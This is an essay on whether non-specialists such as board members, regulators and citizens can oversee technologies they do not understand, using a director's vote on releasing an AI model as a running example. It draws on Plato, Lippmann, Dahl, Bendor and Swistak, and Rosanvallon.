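# Can non-specialists oversee or veto complex technologies they do not understand?

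## What it means to oversee something you do not understand

Non-specialist oversight, the supervision of a technology by people who have no training in it, is common. Ministers license nuclear reactors, judges settle disputes over drug patents, and residents vote on whether their town should host a waste storage site. Critics have long argued that people cannot control what they do not understand. This argument has gained force with artificial intelligence (AI), because even the engineers who train a large model cannot fully explain why it behaves as it does.

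Suppose a director of an AI company spent her career in banking and has no technical training. On Thursday, she and the rest of the board will vote on whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. She has a ninety-page report from the company's own safety team, which shows that the model scored below the company's limit on every test of whether it could help somebody build a weapon. She could not have written the report and cannot rerun the tests, and she does not know whether a different test would have given a different result.

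Some of her difficulty comes from being a non-specialist, a person without training in the field she oversees, though she may be an expert in another. The rest comes from information asymmetry, which means that the people she oversees know more than she does about what they are doing. A professor of machine learning would follow the report much better, but would not have seen the discarded test runs either. Training helps with the first problem, but only access to records, staff and results helps with the second.

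Almost everyone is in the director's position most of the time. A health minister may be a doctor and know nothing about software, and a bridge engineer has no special expertise in vaccines. Specialists can also misjudge where their own field ends. *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* (Moore, 2020) describes how British agriculture ministry experts studying the effect of Chernobyl's fallout on sheep in Cumbria failed to recognise what the local farmers knew, although the farmers were the specialists on those sheep.

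### Steering and checking

Whether the director would control the release by casting her vote depends on the sense of "control". In English the word suggests steering, as when a driver controls a car. French *contrôle* and Russian *kontrol'* chiefly mean inspection. The *contrôleur* on a French train, for example, checks tickets.

The difference caused trouble in arguments over "workers' control" of industry. Maurice Brinton, in a pamphlet for the British group Solidarity (1970), complained that the British left seldom separated control from management, while French and Russian political writers had a word for each (*contrôle* and *gestion*, *kontrol'* and *upravlenie*). He defined "to manage" as to make the decisions oneself, and "to control" as "to supervise, inspect or check decisions initiated by others". Brinton was a partisan who wanted workers to manage and thought checking a poor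 substitute, but scholars with other interests agree about the Russian word. Remington, in *Institution Building in Bolshevik Russia* (1982), gives its core meaning as monitoring, but grants that its exact meaning blurred under the Bolsheviks. *A Genealogy of Kontrol' in Russia* (2016) rejects "public control" as a "grave mistranslation" of a phrase in current Russian law, but it relies on Brinton for its definition and so adds little independent support.

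After the February Revolution of 1917, workers in Petrograd elected factory committees, which soon claimed "workers' control of production". In *Red Petrograd* (1983), the historian S. A. Smith glosses this "control" as supervision and inspection. He argues that several Western historians, who thought the workers wanted to run the factories or even own them, badly misread the movement, at least in its early months. The record of the state arms factories supports his reading. Many of the officers who ran these plants had fled, and the committees were in charge for a few weeks before they handed management back. Their delegates resolved that workers would take no responsibility for the technical or economic organisation of production until the whole economy was socialised. In April they claimed narrower powers: seats on every administrative body for information, access to all official documents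 and accounts, and a right to object to managers who could not keep up normal relations with the workforce.

*Fabrikskommittéerna och den ekonomiska makten* (Mandel, 2017), a Swedish text on the factory committees and economic power, describes a shipyard committee that concluded it could not run the yard but could still check those who did. Its chairman pointed to the complexity of running it and to the workers' inexperience. The committee nevertheless insisted on its right of control, including a right to seek the dismissal of managers through arbitration.

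Translation explains only part of the quarrel. The historians whom Smith criticises worked from Russian sources, and Brinton called the British confusion only "partly terminological" because he suspected some left-wing groups of deliberately maintaining the ambiguity. The committees are also an imperfect precedent for the director, because the skilled workers who set them up knew how production worked, even if they had never managed a shipyard's finances.

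A harder objection is that oversight may be unstable. Brinton thought that when some people decide and others check, the checkers either lose their power or take over. Events in Petrograd give him some support. According to Smith, factory committees there watched supplies in the spring, commissions monitored orders and finances in the summer, and by October committees were running three factories themselves. But Russian manufacturing output fell by 40% between January and September of that year, and some owners were trying to shut their plants. The committees seem to have been responding to this collapse, rather than showing that inspection always leads to control. Accountants have inspected company books for well over a century without taking over the companies.

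### What each task requires

Steering and checking are still rather coarse categories. Remington cites a finer scale from the political scientist Gérard Bergeron, who ranked six degrees of control by strength: domination, direction, limitation, surveillance, verification and consultation. For someone in the director's position, it is more useful to sort the tasks of control by what she would have to know to do them. Those tasks are setting goals, designing, verifying, watching, refusing, and replacing the people in charge.

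**Setting goals** takes knowledge of what people want and what they will put up with. Moore quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that the man who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. But somebody has to turn the goal into a specification. If the board asks only for a model that is "safe enough", the engineers who choose the tests and the passing scores will decide what that means.

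**Designing** a technology takes a different kind of knowledge, the ability to do the work oneself, which the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call contributory expertise. Direction, meaning deciding how a technology is designed and run, takes the same expertise. A director without it who chose the training method would be guessing or repeating what somebody had told her.

**Verifying** means checking whether a claim is true or whether somebody followed a rule. The knowledge this takes varies greatly with the claim. In April 1917 the committee at Petrograd's Cartridge works asked for a scale to check incoming materials. At the Rozenkrantz works the managers denied having any spare materials, but in July the committee found about 65 tonnes of metal, which required no training in metallurgy.

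Some claims in the director's report are of the Rozenkrantz sort. The banker can find out whether the team tested the same version of the model that the company plans to release, whether it fixed the passing score before seeing the results, and whether anyone outside the team repeated the work. These questions are about dates, versions and names, so she is well equipped to ask them. But she can't learn from the answers whether the tests measure the danger at all, because a model could pass an irrelevant test that was properly documented.

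In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether claims, controls or behaviour meet a stated standard. This lets the director rely on knowledge that she lacks, but only if there is a standard to audit against and she has some reason to trust the auditor. She must therefore judge the auditor instead of judging some aspects of the model herself.

**Watching**, or surveillance, means paying attention to the people who build or run the technology, either continuously or when someone raises an alarm. The watcher first needs access. The Petrograd committees wanted their seats on the administrative bodies so that they could see what was going on. The watcher also needs to know normal practice well enough to notice a departure from it, and enough of the field's language to ask about it. Without that language, a watcher with access may attend every meeting and notice nothing. Collins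 and Evans use the term interactional expertise for a command of the language good enough to question practitioners well without being able to do their work. Moore considers it demanding but feasible.

**Refusing** means using a veto, the power to stop or delay a proposal but not to write another. The director can vote no without knowing how to build a better model, but she needs a view about how harmful a mistaken yes or a mistaken no would be. Moore, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, calls this "inductive risk". Anyone who defers to an expert accepts some chance that the expert is wrong, and how much chance to accept is a question of values.

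Let *p* be the probability that the released model causes serious harm, and suppose that such harm would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of 50*p*. Refusing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, because the delay is needless only if the model was safe. Refusing is therefore better when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51 (about 2%). If the harm is only five times as bad as the delay, the threshold rises to 1/6 (about 17%). The director can defend her choice of 50 or 5 as well as any engineer can, but she cannot estimate *p* herself. If the safety team's estimate is off by a factor of ten, her careful weighing of the losses will not correct the error. An overseer could refuse everything without needing an estimate, but would then give up every benefit the technology might have brought.

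**Replacing the people in charge** requires knowing how they have behaved, such as whether they reported bad news promptly and whether last year's assurances proved correct. The committees' right of objection worked this way. It depended on a manager's relations with the workforce, and the committees did not have to prove that he was a bad engineer. But someone must then choose a successor, and choosing a competent one still requires judging expertise.

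### Boards, regulators and publics

Different people handle different tasks. A company's board usually has the formal power to set goals, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve or reject strategy and the largest decisions, and ask managers for almost any document. But its members mostly serve part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

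Regulators get their powers from statute, so those powers vary widely by country and industry. A strong regulator can require a licence before a product goes on sale, inspect premises, demand records, impose fines and order a withdrawal, while a weak one can only publish guidance. Many regulators employ specialists, which narrows the gap in training, but those specialists usually know less about a particular product than the firm that made it. The minister or legislator who oversees the regulator may have no training in the field.

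The public has the least precise means of control. Citizens can vote out a government, object at hearings, go to court, decline to buy, and in some places decide a matter by referendum. Some serve on juries or on citizen panels, small groups of lay people who hear evidence, question experts and reach a recommendation or decision. Voting in ordinary elections doesn't require much technical knowledge. Moore describes an arrangement in which voters report the problems they experience and leave the scrutiny of experts to their representatives, who are not experts themselves. He quotes the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg: "even if voters are uninformed, that does not mean that their votes are uninformative". But while the director can stop a release on Thursday, a voter may have to wait years for the next election.

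### Where the disagreement lies

There are three competing views of what non-specialists can achieve. The first is that nobody can control what they do not understand, so decisions about complex technologies belong with those who do understand them. The most general form of this view is the case for what the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship, rule by a minority chosen for its knowledge and virtue. The second view is that control can consist of verifying, watching and refusing, which take less knowledge than designing. These resemble the powers of oversight, prevention and judgement that the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon attributes to citizens between elections. The third view is that lay people can learn enough for the task if they have time, evidence and the chance to question experts.

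The positions overlap more than their defenders tend to admit. Hardly anyone thinks that the director should design the model, and hardly anyone denies that she can check a date. Peter, in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, gives a reason to doubt that one answer will fit every case: handing a decision to experts is most attractive where expertise exists and a trustworthy authority will act on it, and much less so where the experts themselves disagree. The dispute is sharpest over tasks that seem to need only modest knowledge and may turn out to need a lot, such as judging whether a test measures the right thing. It comes down to four questions:

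- Can a non-specialist tell which expert to believe when experts disagree?
- When the public holds a veto, does it discriminate between good and bad proposals, or does it block them all?
- Can a board govern a company whose product only the managers understand?
- Can regulators and auditors check a technology that its own makers do not fully understand?

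## The case that only those who understand can oversee

If people cannot oversee what they do not understand, there is little point in asking how well boards, regulators and the public oversee technologies they do not understand. The most famous argument that they cannot is Plato's analogy of the ship in the *Republic*.

In the *Republic*, Plato imagines a shipmaster who is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but who is slightly deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. His sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has ever learned to steer and they insist that nobody can teach it. They pester him for command, and they kill or throw overboard any rivals who persuade him. They drug him, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise whoever was best at persuading the shipmaster as a great navigator. The true pilot has studied the winds and everything else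 his art requires, but the sailors call him "a prater, a star-gazer, a good-for-nothing", in Benjamin Jowett's translation.

According to a note by another translator, Paul Shorey, the shipmaster represents the Athenian people. He does not steer, and the sailors do not expect him to. He only has to decide who should, which makes him an overseer. Plato's complaint goes further than the familiar one that amateurs make bad pilots. He thinks an amateur cannot pick a good pilot either, because he will mistake skill at persuasion for skill at sailing. Shortly before the story of the ship, Plato has Socrates ask whether someone who keeps watch over a thing should be blind or sharp-sighted.

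The American journalist Walter Lippmann reached a conclusion similar to Plato's, but without assuming that anyone is as dim as Plato's shipmaster. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that policy issues are so remote from most people's lives that their collective opinion on them will be ill-informed and easy to manipulate. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who ought to follow the play but cannot quite stay awake.

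Lippmann thought citizens struggled to understand public affairs mostly because they lacked time. He spent most of his own time watching public affairs and still could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question, and he had never met a president or a professor who came close. He imagined a citizen deciding whether he should spend Thursday considering the Brooklyn subways or the Manchurian Railway. If the citizen chose the subways, he would know too little about them because he had spent Wednesday on farm credit in Montana. Lippmann doubted that better schooling would help much, since he thought new problems appeared faster than teachers could grasp them, let alone explain them to children. Many citizens did not even try. In Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, only 723,000 of about 1.4 million eligible people voted, and about a quarter of the people whom researchers interviewed about it said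 they had no interest.

On any given issue, Lippmann separates the insiders, who know it well enough to act, from the outsiders, who can only watch. An insider on railways is an outsider on almost everything else. Lippmann wanted to find a role for outsiders that suited their "inherently amateurish equipment", but he did not think it could be judging the substance of policy. John Dewey replied that the public lacked community more than it lacked information. Still, Lippmann's point about time is hard to dismiss, though it applies less strongly to a company director, who has one company to watch, than to a voter, who has a whole government to watch.

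### The argument in three premises

The most useful statement of the case comes from Robert Dahl, who rejected it. Dahl had worried about the problem for decades. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he found it "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in 1985 in a short book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, and in a lecture drawn from it, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985).

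Dahl's guardians need technical knowledge of how the world works, moral understanding of what is good for the community, and virtue, which is the ability and the will to pursue that good. He found versions of the idea of rule by guardians in Plato, Confucius and Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. He thought the abuses of corrupt regimes that had borrowed the idea did not refute it. He tested it on nuclear weapons because few subjects are as complex and none could affect so many people.

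The obvious way for a democracy to handle complexity is to delegate, as a patient delegates her operation to a surgeon without learning surgery. In a passage of the book that Foreign Policy In Focus reproduces, Dahl objects that people must understand enough to set the terms on which they can safely hand over authority. Otherwise they have "alienated" their control, or given it away, and the government becomes a guardianship in practice while keeping the outward forms of democracy. The patient can at least tell whether she can walk after the operation, but citizens who hand over nuclear strategy may get no comparable evidence until a war begins.

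Taken together, these writers supply the materials for a simple argument:

1. Directing a complex technology well takes an understanding of it.
2. Checking the people who direct it takes nearly as much understanding, because a checker without it cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one.
3. Nobody can lend the overseer the understanding she lacks. An adviser can tell her what to conclude, but she would have to know the subject to judge whether the adviser is right.

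If all three premises are true, a person who does not understand a technology can neither direct it nor check it, even with help.

The bank director with the ninety-page safety report illustrates the argument. She cannot tell whether the tests measure the danger, and if she hires a consultant, she will have two reports she cannot assess. If a second consultant disagrees with the first, she may be worse off than when she started. Her situation resembles the one Plato described, because everyone around her wants her vote and some of them are persuasive.

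Hardly anyone disputes the premise about directing. People who think control can consist of checking and refusing dispute the premise about checking, because they think inspecting something is often easier than designing it. People who think lay people can learn enough dispute the premise about lending, and anyone who thinks a lay person can tell which of two disagreeing experts to believe must dispute it too.

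Although this argument gives a reason to expect lay people to oversee badly, it gives no reason to expect specialists to oversee well or in anyone's interest but their own. The case for guardianship also requires the claim that people who understand a technology can safely do without oversight from anyone else. Dahl aimed most of his replies at this claim.

### What technical knowledge leaves open

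In a 1983 pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, the Catholic bishops of the United States asked whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, and whether it may destroy enemy cities after the enemy has destroyed its own. They answered no to the second question. Dahl points out that physicists and generals have no special qualification to answer such questions. He suspects that their training may even dull their moral sense, and that people who plan for nuclear war avoid the moral questions because they find them so disturbing.

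Plato would answer that his guardians are more than technicians, because they know what is good as well as how to bring it about. Dahl replies that no such combined science exists. He suggests a test for anyone who claims to possess it. They would set out their policies in a dozen fields, experts in each field would examine the results, and the rest of us would judge how they did.

Like Moore, Dahl holds that expertise does not settle how much risk to accept. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which an unusual flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. On average, both save 200 people. Most people prefer the certain programme when they read the choice in these words, but most prefer the gamble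 when they read a logically identical version in different words. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

Dahl's nuclear example is harder. Suppose one strategy makes war unlikely, but a war under it would kill nearly the whole population. A second strategy makes war much more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl leaves the probabilities vague, so let the chance of war be 10% under the first strategy and 60% under the second. The expected loss is then about 10% of the population under the first and 15% (a quarter of 60%) under the second. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths will choose the first, while someone who wants above all to avoid annihilation will choose the second. Neither could show that the other is wrong by learning more about missiles.

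Dahl also describes mistakes that specialists made within their own field. The United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, although critics, relying largely on common sense, had warned of the consequences. The Soviet Union copied the idea, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre for North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

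Dahl also describes the "Football", the locked case that holds the codes a US president would use to order a nuclear strike. The official who looked after it from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's wrote that no president could open it and that none had kept up with its changing contents. Dahl counts this against the specialists, but it counts at least as much against the presidents, who were the non-specialists with formal authority over the weapons and, by this account, did not ask what was in the case.

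These replies are convincing against rule by technicians but much weaker against the three premises. Dahl himself holds that sound policy always needs both moral understanding and technical knowledge. If that disqualifies a physicist who has thought little about ethics, it also disqualifies a bishop who has thought little about missiles. Dahl says that whether a country may ever use nuclear weapons first depends partly on how likely a small strike is to grow into a full-scale war, so someone with excellent principles can still make a terrible decision by badly misjudging that probability.

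Dahl therefore needs a way to get technical knowledge to the public, but he offers less on how to do this. According to Schaefer's 1986 review of *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl thought the main problem was poor public information, which modern communications could fix. A writer at Foreign Policy In Focus thought his proposals seemed like "so much tweaking". Better information may also have limited effect. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren traces part of the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy to features of the weapons themselves, and concludes that the two are not sufficiently compatible under any view of what nuclear strategy requires.

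### Guardians with interests of their own

Dahl's better argument against guardians is that they may not stay virtuous. A democracy can, at least on paper, take back a task it has delegated, but a people that accepts guardians can recover its authority only by revolution. Dahl quotes Lord Acton on the corrupting effect of power and John Stuart Mill on the need for people to be able to protect their own interests. He grants that these are rules of prudence, not scientific laws, but thinks twentieth-century history supports them. Authoritarian rulers around the world claimed to be the true guardians of the common good. Their subordinates fed them distorted information, and nobody found a satisfactory way to select guardians, train them, or remove the ones who turned out badly.

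In *The democracy and substantive justice*, the philosopher N. A. Shaveko (2024) criticises several of Dahl's arguments, including the claim that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. He concludes that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others, and that this casts doubt on universal suffrage. He is surely right about competence, but unequal competence would support a restricted vote only if somebody could identify the competent people without abusing the power to do so.

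The political theorist Samuel Bagg builds his defence of elections on this difficulty. In *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), he concedes more than most democrats would, accepting that voters may be as incompetent as their critics claim and rejecting the usual attempts to prove that crowds are wise. The best known of these is the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, if each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55% chance of picking the right one of two options, the majority will pick it more than 99.9% of the time. Bagg points out that real voters talk to one another, so their judgements are not independent. He adds that if the theorem did apply to real elections, they would almost never give the wrong result, which is hard to believe.

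Bagg thinks elections are good at making it harder for the people in power to stay there. He calls the danger "state capture", in which a faction uses the power of the state for its own ends at other people's expense. This could happen under the philosopher Jason Brennan's suggestion that people should have to pass a competence test or reach some level of education before they can vote, much as drivers must pass a driving test. In practice, the politicians in office would set the requirement. Brennan himself guesses that in the United States the Democrats would favour a very low or very high educational requirement, and the Republicans one in the middle, such as a high school diploma. A party with a narrow majority could choose the requirement that suited it, win the next election by more, and then adjust the requirement again.

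Bagg has the same worry about Daniel A. Bell's "political meritocracy", a system modelled on Singapore and an improved China, in which leaders rise by merit and face no competitive elections. Political merit is a vague standard, and the top leaders would decide what it means, so they could gradually promote their allies in the name of merit. Elected leaders also try to entrench themselves, for example by redrawing electoral districts. But their opponents are organised enough to resist, and elected leaders know that those opponents may one day win and retaliate. Bell's system would have to rely mainly on its leaders' self-restraint, which he hopes to strengthen through moral education.

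Bagg's argument is about the harm that removing voters would do in governments, where rival parties compete for office. It does not make voters better judges of a reactor or an AI model, and it applies only partly to technology. Bagg says that merit works fairly well as a standard in science, because scientists mostly agree on what good work looks like and few of their results affect who holds power. Some technical oversight is similar. Engineers can agree on whether a pump meets its specification, and putting that question to a vote would make little sense.

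The argument applies better when the people being overseen define who is competent to oversee them. Suppose a law let only people with ten years' experience building frontier models sit on the body that supervises those models. The members would understand the models, but almost every candidate would come from the companies under supervision, and many would hope to go back.

### Who reviews the last reviewer?

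Dahl and Bagg rely on judgements about how powerful people behave. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak use mathematics to reach a related conclusion. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (2024) models an organisation as a network of people and arrows. An arrow from the lawyer to the engineer, for example, means that the lawyer reviews the engineer's performance. Nobody can review herself, and the arrows must join everyone into one network, since otherwise there would be two organisations.

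Theorem 1 is that no finite organisation can have a reviewer for every member and also be free of review cycles. Suppose a firm has three members, and the lawyer reviews the engineer while the accountant reviews the lawyer. Either the engineer or the lawyer must then review the accountant, and either choice creates a cycle. The firm could hire a fourth person to review the accountant, but that person would also need a reviewer. In any finite organisation, if we go from a member to her reviewer, then to that reviewer's reviewer, and so on, we must eventually return to someone we have already visited. An organisation with infinitely many members could avoid cycles, since number 2 could review number 1, number 3 could review number 2, and so on without end.

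Ordinary hierarchies avoid loops of review by leaving the person at the top without a reviewer. Kings used to explain this by saying that they answered to God, who was perfect and needed no review. Plato's guardians would be similarly exempt, because he thinks they know what is good. Bendor and Swistak assume that everybody is imperfect, so nobody qualifies for the exemption.

A loop alone is a weak safeguard, though. If the lawyer and the accountant review each other, and the lawyer also reviews the engineer, everyone has a reviewer. But the engineer cannot hold the other two to account, and they can go easy on each other at her expense. Bendor and Swistak call such a pair an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group of at least two people, smaller than the whole organisation, who review everyone outside the group and have no reviewers outside it. No smaller group within it can fit the same description.

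Theorem 2 is that an organisation is free of both autocracy and oligarchy if and only if a review cycle links every pair of its members, meaning that a path of reviews runs from each to the other. In the three-person firm, the engineer could review the lawyer, the lawyer the accountant, and the accountant the engineer. In a country the paths are much longer: voters review a president at an election, the president reviews the head of a department, and the head of the department reviews its engineers. Bendor and Swistak consider this mutual accountability the essence of democracy. This is a thin idea of democracy, since three colleagues who review one another's work in a ring would meet it.

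The sociologist Max Weber had explored the problem of officials who know more than their superiors, so Bendor and Swistak call any direct review of a person who has a specialty that her reviewer lacks a "Weberian tension". According to Theorem 3, if every member of an organisation has exactly one specialty, the organisation can avoid these tensions only if all members have the same specialty. In a firm with one engineer, one lawyer and one accountant, every possible review is between people in different fields. If the firm hires more engineers, they can review each other, but at least one review must still be between an engineer and someone from another field.

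That last step depends on the rule that the arrows form a single network, and a defender of professional self-regulation might want to drop that rule. Suppose ten engineers review only each other, and ten lawyers do the same. Everyone has a reviewer from her own field, but the engineers as a group answer to nobody. A town next to a reactor would have reason to worry about that even if every engineer at the plant got a thorough annual review from a colleague.

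Replacing the ring with one learned ruler does not help much. By Theorem 4, an autocracy can avoid Weberian tensions only if one member has mastered every specialty the others have, and Bendor and Swistak add that this member would have to be the autocrat. They estimate that each specialty takes ten years to master, so a working life of fifty years allows for five at most. George Washington's first cabinet had four members, and the US cabinet now has 24. Autocracy does have a slightly lower minimum number of tensions, however. If the lawyer runs the three-person firm alone and reviews both colleagues, there are two cross-field reviews, whereas the ring has three. This matches Theorem 7, which gives a minimum of *c* − 1 tensions for an autocracy with *c* separate groups of specialists and *c* for a democracy.

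### Whether the outsiders' review is any good

According to the theorems, some people must review specialists in fields other than their own if every person and every group is to be accountable. A believer in guardians can reject the requirement that everyone be accountable, arguing that an expert with no reviewer is less dangerous than one who has to please an ignorant reviewer. The theorems don't refute this argument, so the reply has to rest on Dahl's doubts about virtue and Bagg's about entrenchment.

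The model also does not show that the outsiders will do the job well, because an arrow means only that a review takes place. The bank director supplies an arrow whether she signs whatever the safety team sends her or spends a week questioning them. Bendor and Swistak acknowledge this with the example of an army, whose generals will answer either to outsiders who may be incompetent or to nobody.

Bendor and Swistak distinguish easy reviews from hard ones. A review is easy when good information about performance is available, so the head of a veterans' hospital is easier to judge than a secretary of state. They also prove that when members of an organisation acquire specialties that are new to it, and nothing else changes, the number of hard reviews cannot fall. They mention in passing that the specialists under review may now be AI agents. The director's case looks like a hard one, because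 most of her information comes from the people whose work she is judging. The theorems therefore do not weaken the premise that checking takes nearly as much understanding as directing. Bendor and Swistak have shown that somebody must attempt the review, but if the premise is true, that person will usually fail.

A guardian can also accept the theorems in full and still exclude lay people. In the model, a reviewer either has a specialty or lacks it, so a chemical engineer who reviews a nuclear engineer creates the same Weberian tension as a banker would, even though she understands far more of the work. On this view, experts from nearby fields could do most of the reviewing. Physicists could review nuclear engineers, chemists could review physicists, and so on around a large circle, so that nobody has to judge work in a wholly unfamiliar field.

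I find no theorem in Bendor and Swistak's article that rules this out, but two of them limit it.

Theorem 5 concerns overlapping training. Suppose one person knows engineering and law, a second knows only law, and a third knows law and accounting. The first and third can each review the second without any Weberian tension, but nobody can review the first or third without creating one. Theorem 6 extends this to organisations with several groups of specialists, which can avoid these tensions only as oligarchies in which at least one top specialist from each group has a seat. Bendor and Swistak describe this as a coalition of guilds whose members do not answer to one another, citing the Japanese army and navy, which never reconciled their aims in the Second World War.

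The guardian may reply that he never promised to remove every tension, only to keep reviewers close to the specialist's field. That is fair, and for much technical work it is probably the best arrangement. But reviewers who are close to a field can share its loyalties as well as its knowledge. The mathematician John Kemeny led the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a passage Dahl quotes, Kemeny recalled meeting distinguished scientists whose beliefs about the subject bordered on religion, and who had become advocates when they should have been impartial advisers.

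Whether experts in neighbouring fields could do all of the reviewing depends on who counts as a member of the organisation. If some members have no specialty, a review cycle can link every pair of members only if at least one person without a specialty directly reviews a specialist. Otherwise, the specialists would answer only to each other. A country has many members without a specialty, so its experts cannot do all of the reviewing, although an election every few years would be enough to supply the missing review. A laboratory that employs only specialists could rely on experts in neighbouring fields alone, but most of the people whom a serious accident would harm do not work there.

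## The case that control can mean checking and refusing

The case for guardianship is much weaker if checking takes far less understanding than directing. People have checked and obstructed governments for centuries without knowing how to do a minister's job, and some political theorists think the public can check engineers the same way. On this view, Plato asked too much of his shipmaster. The shipmaster would not need to understand the stars to refuse to sail with a pilot who had wrecked his last three ships.

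### Watchdogs, vetoes and judges

In *Counter-Democracy*, Rosanvallon distinguishes legitimacy from trust. A government that wins an election has the right to govern, but voters may still doubt that it will keep its promises. He argues that democracies have always had ways of organising this doubt. As early as 1649, the "Agreement of the Free People of England" combined a demand for universal suffrage with a warning that special interests might take power despite every precaution. He uses "counter-democracy" to mean the lasting forms of distrust that support elections, and divides them into oversight, prevention and judgment.

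Voters at first tried to bind their representatives with instructions, but a representative who cannot change his mind has no reason to listen to a debate. Citizens turned to watching their representatives instead. The French revolutionaries of 1789 called this *surveillance*, a word that lost its appeal after the revolutionary committees' tyranny during the Terror. Rosanvallon points out that watching continues between elections, and that both individuals and organisations can do it. His chapter *The overseers* describes how the press took on much of this work in the nineteenth century, and how citizens' organisations, independent authorities and new methods of evaluation became more important after 1980.

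Prevention goes back to Montesquieu's distinction between the power to act and the power to stop others from acting. Rosanvallon thinks citizens came to rely on it partly because its results are easy to see. Everyone knows when a bill has failed, but people can argue for years about whether a policy they demanded has worked. Opponents also unite more easily than supporters. Residents who dislike a planned incinerator because of the smoke, the lorries or the effect on house prices can all vote no, even if they couldn't agree on what to do with the rubbish.

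Heidenreich (2016), in *Die Organisation des Politischen*, compares this kind of refusal to saying "not like this!", which doesn't require proposing an alternative. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who used the abolition of slavery to show what people can achieve by agreeing on what to reject. People could agree that slavery had to end without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

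Citizens can act as judges by putting a decision or an official on trial. Dilmaç's *La démocratie face à elle-même*, a review of Rosanvallon's book, describes an Athenian procedure that let a citizen challenge a decree after the assembly had passed it. The citizen had to argue that the decree was unjust, but did not have to draft a better one.

Rosanvallon applies some of this to science, drawing on the sociologist Ulrich Beck. He says that citizens cannot weigh technological risks without specialists, so they have to trust specialists and resent having to. In his view, their only recourse is to make scientists explain their thinking and justify what they do. He also quotes three critics of Beck, who object that this puts citizens back at the mercy of the specialists who failed to foresee the problem. This objection is serious if lay people cannot tell a good explanation from one that is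 merely plausible, as argued in the case for guardianship.

Rosanvallon's history shows that people without specialist knowledge can block things, and that they like doing so because a defeated bill is a visible result. But defeating a good bill is also a visible result, so the history does not show that they block the right things.

Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation in technology policy, had earlier offered a framework that citizens could use to check whether a technology is compatible with democracy. In *Democracy and technology*, Sclove (1995) complained that engineers, manufacturers and policymakers rarely consider how their products affect social and political life. He thought democratic politics should take precedence over conventional economic reasoning in decisions about technology. According to a review by Scott London that Elon University quotes, Sclove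 wanted procedures through which citizens could weigh new technologies, oversee their development and regulate it if necessary.

In a passage from his book, also reproduced by Elon University, Sclove applies two of his criteria to electronic networks. A network fails the test of "egalitarian empowerment" if well-equipped people can use it to lobby senators from a distance while their poorer neighbours cannot. It fails the test of "local self-governance" if people become so involved in distant networks that they can no longer govern the places where they live.

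A citizen can apply these tests without knowing how a network carries a message. If Sclove is right that the engineers were not asking such questions, even a crude check by non-specialists has some value. But the tests are hard to apply before a technology is in use. Predicting whether a network will weaken local government is difficult for anyone, and in 1995 hardly anyone had the evidence to do it well.

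### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Some tasks are much harder to do than to check. Suppose somebody wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. A person who tries each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will fail 22 times before finding that 83 divides 8,051. But a person who is given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with a single multiplication.

A good mathematician might find the factors faster by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The checker does not need to notice this, or to know whether the proposer was clever or lucky, or even whether he is usually honest. This is the most favourable case for a non-specialist, because the proposer gives her something she can confirm with knowledge she already has.

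Non-specialists can check some claims about a complex technology without understanding how it works. If a company says that its backup generator will start within ten seconds of a power cut, a director with no engineering training can ask somebody to cut the power and time how long the generator takes to start. She will then know whether it started on time that day, though she can't be sure that it will start next winter.

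Suppose somebody claims that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. A single division with no remainder would refute this, but to confirm it by division, the checker has to try all 24 primes up to 89. She can stop there because the smaller of two factors cannot be larger than the square root, which is just under 90. If the person who made the claim also used division, he did the same 24 divisions, so checking the claim takes as much work as producing it.

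A claim that a technology is safe means that it will not fail seriously in any situation in which people use it. One genuine failure refutes that claim, just as one divisor other than 1 and itself would refute the claim that 8,053 is prime. But 24 divisions are enough to prove that 8,053 is prime, while no number of successful tests proves that a new drug or an AI model is safe, because nobody can list all the situations it will encounter.

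An overseer can use passed tests to estimate an upper limit on how often a product fails. Let *q* be the chance of failure each time somebody uses the product. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance that the product passes all *n* tests is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 successful tests, an overseer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if people use the product a million times a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 failures a day.

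The calculation also assumes that the testers chose their cases at random from real use. If they chose easy cases, the 0.3% figure means very little, and the bank director could not tell from her report whether they had.

Checking a technology takes less effort than producing it, but this supports refusal better than certification. One serious failure gives a director a good reason to vote no, but even after seeing a thousand successful tests, the director still has to ask a specialist what was being tested.

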